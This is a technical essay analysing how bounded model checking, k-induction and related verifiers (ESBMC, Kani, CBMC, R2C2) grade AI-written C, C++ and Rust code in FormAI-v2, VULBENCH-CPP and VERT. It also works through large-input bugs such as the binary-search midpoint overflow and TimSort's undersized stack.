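The gap is wider still between k = 1 at 1,000 seconds and k-induction at 300 seconds. Although k-induction had less time, it produced 67 fewer passes and 63 more failures. At most 21 of the additional failures can come from programs unknown at k = 1. If the same 13 programs gave errors in both runs, at least 42 programs passed at one iteration and then failed under k-induction. That is 8% of the 538 passes, and the true figure is probably nearer 12%.

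Tihanyi and colleagues adopted k-induction with a limit of 500 seconds, and the final command passed 416 programs and failed 519. The run at k = 1 had passed 538 and failed 428. Removing the bound cannot explain all of this difference, because the k-induction run at 300 seconds had already passed 471 programs, and a longer time limit does not undo a proof. The final command also checks for arithmetic overflow and memory leaks, while the table of trial runs does not record which checks were on. Additional checks would explain why fewer programs passed than at 300 seconds and why the number of violations rose from 1,678 to 2,116.

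Simply removing ESBMC's unrolling limit does not work either. With no bound, no incremental mode and ten seconds per program, ESBMC left 887 of the 1,000 programs unknown, while k-induction with the same time limit left 57.

The trial table lists 494 passes at 30 seconds for each of three modes, k-induction, incremental checking and falsification. Falsification only searches for bugs and cannot prove a program safe, so in that run at least, "passed" cannot mean that ESBMC proved safety. The paper does not explain what "passed" means there.

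### The full dataset

FormAI-v2 began with 331,000 programs written by nine models. The researchers removed 20,469 near-duplicates and checked the remaining 310,531 with k-induction and a limit of 500 seconds per program. They kept `--overflow` and `--multi-property` from the original command and added `--memory-leak-check`, `--unlimited-k-steps` and two options that only make the output more detailed.

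`--unlimited-k-steps` removes the default maximum of 50 for k, so only the 500-second time limit and the machine's memory limit the search. The machine had 192 processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory. According to the paper, a longer time limit would have exhausted the memory with 192 checks running at once.

ESBMC found violations in 192,757 programs (62.07%) and passed 25,674 (8.27%). It reached no verdict on 26.99%, and another 2.67% ended in an error. The paper reports 765,366 violations, or 3.97 per file, but that average covers only the failing programs. The average over all programs is about 2.5.

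The dataset's 8.27% pass rate does not fit the experiment on 1,000 programs. A random sample of that size should contain about 83 passes, but the same command passed 416. Removing near-duplicates affected only 6% of the programs, so it can't explain the gap. The time limit can't explain it either, because k-induction with a limit of just one second passed 474 programs in the sample and left a smaller share unknown than a 500-second limit did in the full dataset. The paper offers no explanation. The sample is still useful for comparing settings on the same programs, but not for estimating how often ESBMC passes AI-written code.

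The rise from 51.24% to 62.07% does not measure the share of faults that the bound of 1 had hidden, because the time limit, the checks and the selection of programs changed along with the bound, and the published totals do not separate their effects. The same limitation applies to a closer comparison using only programs by GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote all of the original dataset and 76,168 of the programs in FormAI-v2. Its failure rate rose from 54% of the classified programs to 65.07%.

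### How the ranking of the models turns over

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer measurements such as VULBENCH-CPP cover AI-written C++. The old ranking is still worth a look for what it owes to timeouts:

| Model | Passed | Rank by most passes | Failed | Rank by fewest failures | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 15.48% | 1 | 52.71% | 2 | 29.52% |
| Llama2-13B | 12.36% | 2 | 51.30% | 1 | 31.78% |
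| Gemma-7B | 11.62% | 3 | 67.01% | 9 | 16.30% |
| Falcon2-11B | 10.28% | 4 | 63.16% | 6 | 24.56% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 9.49% | 5 | 63.91% | 7 | 24.13% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.36% | 6 | 62.08% | 5 | 25.88% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.29% | 7 | 65.07% | 8 | 26.09% |
| Falcon-180B | 6.48% | 8 | 62.07% | 4 | 28.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.23% | 9 | 57.14% | 3 | 36.77% |

Gemma-7B has the third-highest pass rate but also the highest failure rate, while GPT-4o-mini has the lowest pass rate and the third-lowest failure rate. (The paper's text ranks GPT-4o-mini third by passes, which contradicts the paper's percentages.) GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest programs, averaging 104 lines, and ESBMC timed out on more than a third of them. Gemma-7B wrote the shortest, averaging 67 lines, and had the fewest timeouts. Programs that time out count as neither passes nor failures, so a model with many timeouts can rank badly by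 pass rate and well by failure rate.

The unknown programs could change the order of the models. If all of them were safe, the pass rate would rise from 4.23% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini, from 11.62% to 28% for Gemma-7B, and from 15.48% to 45% for CodeLlama-13B. The ranges of all nine models overlap between 15.48% and 28%, so these results do not establish that any model writes safe programs more often than another.

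Tihanyi and colleagues also see no clear winner. They suggest violations per line as perhaps the fairest measure, and GPT-4o-mini comes first on it.

### Faults that a single iteration exposes

Checking with a bound of 1 found 428 failing programs in the sample, 87% of the 491 that k-induction found in 300 seconds. The share is high because most violations do not depend on a loop running many times. In FormAI-v2, null-pointer dereferences make up 37.83% of all violations and "buffer overflow on scanf" makes up 27.99%. The same two types accounted for about 61% of violations in the original dataset.

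A null-pointer violation typically arises when a program uses the result of `malloc` without checking that the allocation succeeded. ESBMC's documentation has an example with two loops of over a hundred iterations each. ESBMC reports the violation on a line that runs before either loop, where the program writes through a pointer returned by `malloc` that may be null.

An ESBMC setting determines whether this counts as a fault. According to ESBMC's *Memory Model*, the tool assumes by default that any allocation may fail, and `--force-malloc-success` turns this off. Neither FormAI command includes that option. With it, ESBMC would report fewer violations in the same programs at any bound.

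The `scanf` label covers two different problems. `scanf("%s", name)` copies whatever the user types and can write past the end of `name`. `scanf("%d", &number)` stores one integer, however many digits the user types, so it does not overrun a buffer, but Tihanyi and colleagues count two buffer overflows in a GPT-4 program that reads two integers this way. The risk with `%d` is that the number is too large for the variable. Qt's *CertC INT05*, a rule taken from the SEI CERT C coding standard, warns of a "potential numeric overflow" for this reason. The published totals combine `%s` and `%d`, so some of the 214,255 findings under this label are less serious than its name suggests.

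Array-bounds violations are more likely to need several iterations, as with the two-byte buffer above. The three main types together make up about 9% of the total. A bound of 1 would have missed more violations in a dataset with more of these and fewer unchecked pointers.

### What an unbounded success still assumes

When k-induction succeeds on a FormAI-v2 program, the result holds for any number of loop iterations and every input that ESBMC models, but only for the properties that ESBMC checked. Tihanyi and colleagues list 33 types of violation, mostly errors in memory use and arithmetic. The list doesn't include injection attacks, cryptographic weaknesses, design flaws or failures to do what the prompt asked.

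The proof also relies on hand-written models that stand in for C library and runtime functions, as ESBMC's *Operational Models* explains. If a model allows fewer behaviours than the real function, ESBMC can miss a fault at every k. If it allows more, the counterexample may not occur on a real machine. *The FormAI Dataset* calls a failed verification 100% certain, but that depends on how accurate the models are.

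Some programs may pass because they do very little. Tihanyi and colleagues leave open whether the passing programs follow better coding practices or simply take no user input, which removes the most common opportunities for error. This matters to anyone who would use the 8.27% of programs that pass as examples of safe code.

Finally, the checker can be wrong. While labelling FormAI-v2, the researchers reported seventeen bugs in ESBMC, and its developers had fixed thirteen by the time of publication. Some of the seventeen were in the implementation of k-induction, which turns a bounded search into an unbounded proof. A failed check supplies input values that someone can try on the compiled program. The labels for successful programs include nothing similar to test, so an error in the inductive step could cause ESBMC to pass a faulty program, and the label would not reveal it.

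## VULBENCH-CPP and VERT: a bounded check as one grade among several

A checker's verdict is easier to judge when other tools have graded the same program. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran ESBMC on C++ programs alongside tests, static analysis and run-time checks. In *VERT*, Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024) ran random tests on AI-written Rust translations, then two kinds of Kani check.

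### Four graders and 8,918 programs

The C++ dataset, VULBENCH-CPP, contains programs for 851 competitive-programming tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs. The other 1,695 are human solutions that the contests accepted before 2021.

The first grade comes from a task's public tests, though 291 tasks have none. The second comes from two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, which look for suspicious patterns in the source code. The third comes from *sanitizers*, checks that the compiler builds into a program to report memory errors and undefined behaviour while the tests run. The fourth comes from ESBMC 8.0.0. In the paper's first version, from July 2026, ESBMC runs with an unwinding bound of 10 and a limit of 60 seconds per program. The command turns on overflow checks (`--overflow-check`) and turns off unwinding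 assertions (`--no-unwinding-assertions`) and division-by-zero checks (`--no-div-by-zero-check`).

A revised version from November keeps the bound and the time limit and still turns unwinding assertions off, so a "SUCCESS" may be a truncated pass. For the revision, the researchers edited program sources before the check, and the verdicts changed a great deal:

| ESBMC verdict | July | November |
|---|---|---|
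| FAILED (counterexample found) | 661 | 2,058 |
| SUCCESS | 1,551 | 1,501 |
| TIMEOUT | 1,621 | 3,036 |
| PARSE_ERROR (ESBMC could not read the program) | 5,039 | 2,315 |
| ERROR | 46 | 8 |

Parse errors fell by 2,724, but the number of passes did not rise. Failures and timeouts each rose by about 1,400. Among programs with a verdict, the share that failed rose from 30% to 58%, although the bound and the time limit stayed the same.

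The July version also mentions a run with a bound of 20 and a 120-second limit, which produced 832 failures and covered 16.8% of the programs. If "covered" means that ESBMC reached a verdict, as it does for the main run, about 670 programs passed, down from 1,551. Failures rose by only 171, so most of the lost passes must have become inconclusive. Larger bounds had the same effect in FormAI's trial runs.

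### What a bound of 10 covers

In the program for the "Divisor Subtraction" task, an integer overflows only after 2^31 iterations of a loop. ESBMC appears from its logs to count evaluations of the loop condition. If so, a run can finish at most nine iterations and still reach the code after the loop, and the check fully covers only nine of the run lengths from 1 to 2^31, or about four in a billion. ESBMC could not unroll the loop anywhere near 2^31 times in 60 seconds.

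The share is also small for more ordinary limits. If a task allows up to 100,000 numbers and the program reads them in a loop before doing anything else, ESBMC checks the whole program only for inputs of one to nine numbers, or 0.009% of the permitted sizes. For longer inputs, it checks the first ten iterations of the reading loop and then drops the run, so it never checks the computation that follows.

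ESBMC also checks inputs that a task would never supply, because no harness restricts them. In a Gemma program for "Bear and Raspberry", it found that `n - 1` overflows when `n` is the most negative integer. The program uses `n - 1` as a loop limit, so `n` is presumably a count, and a contest would hardly supply a negative one. Mahmud and colleagues turned off the division-by-zero check because unconstrained inputs caused false alarms.

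### Where ESBMC and the sanitizers disagree

In the November version, ESBMC flags 1,160 programs that the sanitizers do not, and the sanitizers flag 537 that ESBMC does not. Programs flagged by both make up only 7% of those flagged by either.

Of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, 99 had passed ESBMC. ESBMC reached no verdict on the other 438 because it couldn't read them or finish checking them. At most 99 of the misses can therefore be due to the bound.

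Some of those 99 may have another cause. A Gemma program for "Blocked Points" computes `4 * n * (n + 1)` in a 32-bit integer, which overflows when n is 23,170 or more. The sanitizer reported the overflow on 30 of 50 tests, but ESBMC passed the program. The faulty line is not in a loop, so a larger bound would not have helped. The July version attributes the miss to `--overflow-check` covering only unsigned arithmetic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same option caught the signed overflow in "Bear and Raspberry".

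The 1,160 programs that only ESBMC flagged are harder to interpret. Some fail on legitimate inputs that the tests never tried, and others fail only on values that the task forbids, but the published totals do not separate the two groups. ESBMC flagged 60.1% of the human programs with a verdict. The contests had accepted all of these programs, so I expect forbidden values to account for many of the failures.

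### The twofold risk comes from the sanitizers alone

Mahmud and colleagues' main finding is that AI-written code is about twice as likely as human code to trigger a confirmed runtime violation. This finding does not use ESBMC's results. The sanitizers reported errors in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and in 2.6% of the human ones. In a regression on 4,961 programs that adjusted for differences between tasks and for how many tests each program passed, the odds of a sanitizer error were 2.15 times as high for AI code, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.52 to 3.03.

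ESBMC now flags 56.9% of the AI programs with a verdict, slightly less than the human share, for an odds ratio of 0.75. In July the ratio was 1.83, but that comparison included only 96 human programs and was not statistically significant. The ratio fell below 1 once ESBMC could read more of the programs, so neither figure is good evidence about who writes safer code.

The twofold figure may not hold for a grader who already rejects every program that fails a test. According to the July version, among programs that passed all their tests, the sanitizers flagged 1.8% of those written by AI and 3.6% of those written by humans. These rates are not adjusted for task difficulty.

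### VERT's reference program

VERT translates C, C++ and Go programs into Rust. It checks each translation for differences in behaviour from the original, so it needs a version of the original that Kani can read. To produce one, VERT compiles the source program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that many languages can target, and then converts the result into Rust with a tool called rWasm. The output is almost unreadable, but it should behave like the original if the compiler and rWasm are correct. Yang and colleagues use it as the reference program and discard it after the check.

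A language model separately writes a readable translation. The harness gives the translation and the reference program the same input and asserts that neither crashes and that their outputs are equal. To build the harness, VERT needs a sample call with a known result, such as reversing 123 to get 321. It changes these constants, compiles again and finds what changed in the reference program. The harness inserts its own inputs in those places.

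The sample call also bounds the size of vectors and other inputs without a fixed size. The harness generates these inputs only up to the size in that call, so if the sample vector has five elements, no stage tests a longer one.

Each translation then goes through up to three stages, with 120 seconds for each:

- Random tests run both programs on generated inputs and compare the outputs.
- The bounded check runs Kani with an unwinding bound k and no unwinding assertions, so success may be a truncated pass.
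- The full check turns the unwinding assertions on and raises the bound until they hold, so success is a complete pass.

A timeout in either Kani stage counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues write that a successful full check guarantees a translation "without any error", but they acknowledge that it would miss differences on larger vectors. For a function that takes a vector, the guarantee covers only the sizes the harness allows.

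### How many translations survive each stage

The best results came from Anthropic's Claude 2, a model from 2023. VERT allowed it up to 20 attempts per program and showed it the counterexamples from failed checks:

| | C++ | C | Go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source programs | 569 | 520 | 341 | 1,430 |
| Translation compiled | 539 | 339 | 317 | 1,195 |
| Passed random tests | 295 | 209 | 195 | 699 |
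| Passed bounded check | 233 | 193 | 159 | 585 |
| Passed full check | 19 | 15 | 9 | 43 |

By these counts, 49% of the programs passed the random tests, 41% passed the bounded check and 3% passed the full check. The abstract gives 54% and 42% for the first two, out of 1,394 programs. Only 43 of the 585 translations that passed the bounded check also passed the full one.

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the amount of computation that unrolling requires. Of the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% loop explicitly over an input. Delmas and colleagues consider a complete bound practical when the number of iterations does not depend on the input, a condition that most of these programs do not meet.

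The separate counts also show the effect of the counterexamples. When Claude 2 retried without seeing them, 644 translations passed the random tests but only 109 passed the bounded check. When it saw them, 699 passed the tests and 585 passed the check. Someone who saw only the test results would have thought the feedback made little difference. However, the model revised its code against the same check that graded it, and that check gave no information about runs beyond k.

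Yang and colleagues also tried 14 C programs that make heavy use of pointers. Seven translations passed the random tests. Of those, two passed the bounded check and five timed out. For these five they used Verus, a Rust verifier that relies on hand-written specifications and loop invariants, and proved three equivalent to the original. A function that tests whether a list is sorted needed six lines of specification for seven lines of code, and one that parses an integer needed 92 lines for 15. Verus could not handle the remaining two translations because of how they return pointers.

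### Newer translations, checked again

Later translation systems have mostly relied on testing. *Heimdall* (2026), a paper on a tool for moving Linux kernel extensions to Rust, surveys C-to-Rust translators and singles out VERT for its bounded equivalence check. Other translators use methods such as differential fuzzing, which runs both programs on the same random inputs and compares the results. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes one such system and calls this form of equivalence checking "weak".

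Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, ran VERT's checks on new translations of its C programs. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol wrote the 519 translations. VERT unrolled each loop up to 14 times, with 120 seconds for the random tests and 120 for the bounded check. Kim and colleagues also applied their own tool, R2C2, in which AI agents write a proof for each translation and the proof assistant Rocq checks it. These proofs have no limit on loop iterations, so they provide a way to test VERT's verdicts:

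| R2C2's result | VERT: passed | VERT: counterexample | VERT: no result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 152 | 120 | 214 | 486 |
| Counterexample | 5 | 12 | 9 | 26 |
| No result | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 158 | 132 | 229 | 519 |

None of the 158 translations that VERT passed turned out to be wrong. R2C2 proved 152 of them correct and reached no result on one. It raised false alarms on the other five, which can happen when the C program has undefined behaviour that disappears during compilation.

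VERT's rejections were much less reliable. It reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and Kim and colleagues found that none was genuine. In 65 cases the harness supplied invalid inputs, such as an array with an unrelated length. In another 32, VERT required identical outputs even where the C program's behaviour is undefined. In the remaining 23, preprocessing had changed the program, for example by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones. A larger unwinding bound would not have corrected any of these errors.

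R2C2 found three wrong translations, and VERT gave no valid counterexample for any of them. Two differ from the C program only when memory allocation fails. The third differs on a string of 2^32 + 3 characters. Both versions store the string's length in a 32-bit integer, which truncates it to 3, and create an array of four elements. The C program copies three characters and stops, but the Rust program tries to copy the whole string and panics when it tries to store the fourth character.

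That panic occurs in the fourth iteration of the Rust loop, well within a bound of 14. The check still can't reach it, because the harness would have to allow an input string of more than four billion characters.

R2C2's proofs have limits too. They apply only to inputs that satisfy restrictions the researchers chose by hand, and they depend on R2C2's models of library functions and the compiled code. R2C2 also took longer, averaging 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, compared with at most four minutes for VERT's two checks.

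### What separate columns preserve

VULBENCH-CPP runs its graders independently, so a program can fail one and pass another, and a reader can count the disagreements. VERT runs its checks in sequence, and the drop from one stage to the next is the number of translations that the later check rejected. Because Kani, the bounded checker, never runs on programs that failed the random tests, VERT's table cannot show how many of the faults caught by those tests Kani would have missed.

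A single pass rate would depend heavily on what counts as a pass. In VULBENCH-CPP's November results, 17% of the programs pass ESBMC if a pass requires "SUCCESS", but 77% pass if ESBMC only has to find no counterexample. In VERT, "verified" could mean the 41% that passed the bounded check or the 3% that passed the full one. The paper's introduction uses the word even more loosely when it reports that VERT produces a "verified" translation 43%, 46% and 43% more often for C++, C and Go, since the results section gives the same three figures for random tests.

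Kim and colleagues combine VERT's random tests and bounded check into one result, so their table does not show how many of the 229 translations without a result had already passed the tests. Yang and colleagues count the two separately for the older translations, and the bounded check stopped 114 that had passed the random tests. Their table does not divide these into counterexamples and timeouts, and the later run produced 120 false counterexamples, so it would be unsafe to assume that all 114 translations were wrong.

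## Defects that appear only on large inputs: binary search, TimSort and reproduced vulnerabilities

On a string of more than four billion characters, the Rust translation panics in the fourth iteration of its loop, so the limit on input size, not the loop bound, hid the fault. Human programmers made similar mistakes long before language models wrote code. Two such mistakes, both in Java's standard library, are documented well enough to calculate the input size at which the program fails.

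### A midpoint that overflows above a billion elements

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a fault in the binary search that he wrote for Java's library. It went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same fault for two decades, in a search that Bentley had proved correct and then tested. For an array of n elements, the search is:

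```
low = 0, high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] is below key:   low = mid + 1
    if a[mid] is above key:   high = mid - 1
    if they are equal:        return mid
```

The largest value of a 32-bit signed integer is 2^31 − 1. If `low + high` exceeds it, the sum wraps around to a negative number, so `mid`, which is half the sum, is also negative. Java then throws an exception when the program reads `a[mid]`, while in C the result is unpredictable.

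Inside the loop, `low` is at most `high`, and `high` is at most n − 1. This gives the shortest array that can overflow:

```
low + high ≤ 2(n − 1)
overflow requires 2(n − 1) ≥ 2^31, so n ≥ 2^30 + 1
```

Binary search overflows on an array of 2^30 + 1 elements if the key is larger than every element. The search moves right each time and keeps half of the remaining elements, rounded down, until only the last one is left. `low` and `high` then both equal 2^30, so their sum is 2^31. Bloch puts the threshold at 2^30 elements, which is one too low, because the largest possible sum at that length is 2^31 − 2.

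At this minimum length, the overflow comes in the 31st and last iteration. Longer arrays overflow sooner. With n = 2^31 − 1, the same search goes wrong almost at once:

| Iteration | low | high | low + high | mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2^31 − 2 | 2^31 − 2 | 2^30 − 1 |
| 2 | 2^30 | 2^31 − 2 | 3 × 2^30 − 2, which overflows | −2^29 − 1 |

The second iteration can overflow for any array of 1,431,655,766 or more elements, so an unwinding bound of 2 reaches the fault if the harness allows arrays that long. If the harness caps arrays at 16 elements, the sum never exceeds 15 + 15 = 30, and no unwinding bound reveals the fault. A search of 16 elements takes at most five iterations, so a bound of 6 gives a complete pass even though the fault is still there.

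The checker can find this overflow without representing two billion array elements. A harness can leave n unconstrained and replace each read of `a[mid]` with an unconstrained value. CBMC's signed-overflow check should then fail within two iterations. Unconstrained values could produce a search that no sorted array allows, but a sorted array can produce a search that always moves right.

Bentley's proof missed the fault for a different reason. Bentley assumed the midpoint line computes the average of two numbers, which is true of mathematical integers but not always of 32-bit ones. A proof that covers every array length can therefore miss a fault that a bit-level check would find on a large enough array. Bloch concludes that a program needs tests even after someone has proved it correct.

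One of Bloch's repairs is `low + (high - low) / 2`, the form used in the 16-element search from CBMC's manual. His first repair for C was also flawed because it added the two signed integers before converting the sum, and the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

### TimSort's undersized stack

TimSort is the default sorting algorithm in Python and Android, and in Java for objects. A research group found a fault in it in 2015 while trying to prove the Java version correct. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account.

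TimSort divides the array into segments that are already in order, and extends short segments to at least 16 elements (the last one may be shorter). It keeps the segments' lengths on a stack until it merges them. After adding a segment, it merges neighbouring segments as needed. This is meant to keep each segment longer than the next one on the stack, and longer than the next two combined.

These conditions are meant to keep the stack short. If they hold, the segment lengths grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the newest segment to the oldest, so only a few dozen segments fit into any array. The developers relied on this to fix the stack size in Java at 40 entries for arrays of 119,151 elements or more, which is one more entry than the conditions require for the longest possible array.

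However, the merging code checks only the newest three segments. De Gouw and colleagues give an example in which that is not enough:

| Stage | Segment lengths, oldest first | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| A segment of 30 arrives | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | Merges 25 and 20, because 25 is less than 20 + 30 |
| After the merge | 120, 80, 45, 30 | Stops, because 80 exceeds 45 + 30 and 45 exceeds 30 |

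The oldest segment now violates the second condition, since 120 is less than 80 + 45, but the code does not check that far down the stack. TimSort still sorts this array correctly, but segments deep in the stack can be shorter than the developers assumed, so more of them fit into an array of a given length.

De Gouw and colleagues built arrays that cause as many of these violations as they could. At 67,108,864 elements (2^26), the stack needs 41 entries but has only 40, so Java throws an out-of-bounds exception. This length is not a proven minimum for the crash. Android reserved only 19 entries for smaller arrays, so it crashed on an array of 65,536 elements, which needs 21.

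### How the proof attempt exposed the fault

The group used KeY, a tool for proving that Java code meets its specification on all inputs. Each method has a contract, which states what must be true when the method starts and what must be true when it ends. KeY verifies each method separately and relies on the contracts of any methods called within it.

The proof has to show that the stack has a free entry when the method that adds a segment is called. This follows only if the two conditions hold for every segment already there, so the merging method has to guarantee them when its loop ends. The loop's checks establish the conditions for the newest three segments, and merging does not affect the oldest ones. But the fourth-newest segment may now have a longer neighbour, and the original code does not check that segment, so the proof cannot be completed for it.

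De Gouw and de Boer write that they could not prove TimSort correct because it was broken. Unlike a counterexample from a bounded checker, the failed proof did not supply an input that crashes the program, so they had to work one out from the missing case.

A bounded check could have found the cause of the crash, but not the crash itself. The five segments in the example contain only 275 elements, and the merging loop runs twice. A harness could give the merging method five freely chosen lengths, assume that the two conditions held before the last segment arrived, and assert them for all segments afterwards. That assertion should fail, whereas an assertion that the sort never crashes would fail only on an array about 244,000 times as long. The developers had already written the conditions in a comment above the merging code, so anyone could have turned them into this more useful assertion.

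The group's recommended repair also checks the fourth-newest segment. They used KeY to prove that the repaired sort always terminates and never throws an exception, but they did not prove that its output is sorted. Python adopted this repair, and Android adopted a variant that was also verified with KeY. The developers of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, kept the merging code and enlarged the stack.

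Java's developers based the new stack size on a pen-and-paper argument from the 2015 paper, which claimed that two neighbouring segments could not both violate the conditions. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) showed that this claim was false and constructed an input that needed 50 stack entries, when Java reserved at most 49. They also proved that the original merging code never needs more than 86 entries for an array that Java can index. Java's developers had enlarged the stack twice, and both enlarged stacks could still overflow.

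### Which limit hides which defect

The midpoint fault needs a higher input cap but almost no unrolling, while TimSort's crash needs both long arrays and many iterations. Other kinds of defect depend on the limits in other ways:

| What hides the defect | Example | Raise the loop bound? | Raise the input cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buffer size | `fill` writes past its 16-byte buffer | Yes, to 17 | Yes, above 16 |
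| Arithmetic on a size | Binary-search midpoint | No, 2 is enough | Yes, to about 1.43 billion |
| Accumulated arithmetic | A 32-bit total of byte values | Yes, to about 8.4 million | Yes, to about 8.4 million |
| Growth of a data structure | TimSort's stack | Yes | Yes; 67 million elements are enough |
| Rare state after many steps | An 8-bit message counter that returns to zero | Yes, past 256 | No |
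| Non-termination | A search that never moves `low` | No | No |

For a fixed buffer, which limits have to rise depends on what controls the loop. In `fill`, the input sets the number of iterations, so both limits have to rise. If a program always copies 20 bytes into a 16-byte buffer, only the loop bound has to rise.

The bound needed to expose an overflow in accumulated arithmetic varies even more. Suppose a loop adds x to a signed 32-bit total. If x can be any 32-bit integer, the total can overflow at the second addition. If x is a byte of at most 255, overflow takes at least 8,421,505 additions. If x is always 1, it takes 2^31. The same line of code can fail at a bound of 2 or only far beyond any practical bound, and its author can work out which from the type of x.

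In the message-counter example, a device reads one short message in each iteration and numbers it with an 8-bit counter. The fault appears only when the counter returns to zero, whatever the size of the messages. A check can skip the first 255 messages by starting from an arbitrary counter value, but like the inductive step of k-induction, it may then fail on states that the device never reaches.

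An infinite loop exceeds every loop bound, even when the input is tiny. If a binary search sets `low = mid` instead of `low = mid + 1`, searching a one-element array for a value larger than its element never ends. Without unwinding assertions, the checker discards this run at every bound and reports a pass. With them, it reports a failed unwinding assertion at every bound, the same failure it reports when the bound is slightly too small.

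If the counterexample shows the same values of `low` and `high` in two successive iterations, and the loop reads no new input, the loop will repeat forever. The programmer can also count the iterations and assert that the count never exceeds n. For one element, this assertion fails in the second iteration, so the checker reports the endless loop as an ordinary violation.

### The small scope hypothesis

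Many defects appear even on small inputs. Daniel Jackson of MIT, who created the design language Alloy, based Alloy's analysis on the *small scope hypothesis*. Momtahan states the hypothesis in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". A *scope* is a limit on the number of objects of each type, such as five servers and five requests.

A small scope can still contain many cases. A relation between five objects and five others has 25 pairs, each present or absent, so there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible relations. The analyser covers all of them, including odd arrangements that someone writing tests would probably not think of.

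Alloy users have supported the hypothesis by repeating an analysis at several scopes and finding that a small scope would have caught every bug they discovered. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the analysis could not have found bugs that appear only beyond the largest scope tried.

Mutation testing partly avoids this problem, because the experimenters insert the faults themselves. In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues used it on programs written as logical rules, whose solutions a solver computes, and found that a rather limited scope was sufficient. But mutation testing usually makes small changes to single expressions, so the result applies to faults of that kind. Momtahan notes that for some Alloy formulas, a theorem can give a scope beyond which no new counterexample exists, so the hypothesis isn't needed.

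Ordinary code also contains constants that set how large an input must be to trigger a fault. With signed w-bit integers, the midpoint calculation in binary search overflows once the array has at least 2^(w−2) + 1 elements, which is over a billion for 32 bits and 65 for 8 bits. In C, changing the variables to an 8-bit type would not reproduce the fault, because C widens small integers before adding them.

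Shrinking a buffer is easier. If the buffer in `fill` had 4 bytes instead of 16, the bad write would happen in the fifth iteration. A pass on the smaller version proves nothing about the original, but a counterexample shows the programmer which line to examine.

### Putting 89 vulnerabilities back into embedded code

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), Amusuo, Patil and colleagues tested small bounds on real vulnerabilities. They chose 89 published memory-safety defects in four embedded operating systems: FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. One researcher put the defects back by reversing their fixes, usually by removing or disabling a validation check. Others wrote 73 harnesses for the affected functions, knowing that each function had contained a defect but not what it was.

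The researchers ran the harnesses in CBMC 6.3.1. They started every loop bound at 1 and raised a bound only if the coverage report showed an unreached line. They then refined the harness's assumptions until they had explained or fixed every reported memory violation. A harness could be considered finished even if its loops could run beyond their bounds, because the completion criteria did not include the unwinding assertions.

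| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Exposed at the bounds chosen for coverage | 66 |
| Exposed after raising a loop bound | 4 |
| Exposed after raising the limit on string length | 1 |
| Exposed after including another source file | 3 |
| Missed: needed another source file, which exhausted memory | 6 |
| Missed: memory ran out before the defect was back in the code | 4 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

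The first check exposed 74% of the defects. According to the paper's abstract, "increased BMC bounds" exposed another 9%, but that figure includes the three defects that needed another source file. Only five defects, or 6%, needed a higher limit on loops or strings. The harnesses also revealed 19 new defects, 17 of them out-of-bounds reads or writes.

All five defects that needed a higher limit involved fixed-size buffers. Four came from copying strings, and one of these needed strings of 32 characters when the default limit was 20. Coverage did not reveal the problem because the first iteration of a copying loop executes the same line that later writes past the end. The same would happen with `fill`, where one iteration reaches every line but the fault occurs in the 17th.

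Of the 92 loops that needed a bound of their own, 63% needed only 2 or 3 iterations for full coverage. These included every loop over a linked list or variable-length data. Loops inside string and memory-comparison functions needed more, up to 65. These counts measure the iterations needed to reach every line, not to expose every defect.

Low loop bounds kept the checks fast, with a median running time of 25 seconds. In this sample, leaving out code hid more defects than low loop bounds did. Nine defects were in functions from source files that the harness did not include, and for six of these, adding the file exhausted the machine's 188 GB of memory.

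An input limit can also exclude small inputs. FreeRTOS engineers had already written harnesses for eight of the functions. One harness fixed the packet length at an invalid value, so the check reached only about 11% of the code. Others fixed the packet size instead of setting a maximum, which can hide defects that only shorter packets trigger.

The results support the small scope hypothesis for this kind of software, but the researchers' choice of defects favours it. All 89 were already known, so the sample excludes defects that have gone unnoticed because they need enormous inputs. Removing a validation check also tends to create a fault that one malformed message can trigger. Amusuo and colleagues make no claim about software outside embedded systems.

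### What carries over to AI-written code

A given piece of code fails at the same input size whoever wrote it. If a language model writes a binary search that computes the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2` in 32-bit integers, the sum overflows at the same array length as in Bloch's. The samples of human-written code do not show how often models write such code, or whether the smallest input that triggers a fault tends to be larger or smaller in their programs than in human ones.

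The contest programs, Rust translations and FormAI sample discussed earlier show that models write code with faults that appear only beyond small loop bounds, but they don't show how common such faults are. The count of FormAI programs that passed at one iteration and then failed under k-induction is likely too low, because k-induction would probably run out of time before reaching a fault that first appears after thousands of iterations.

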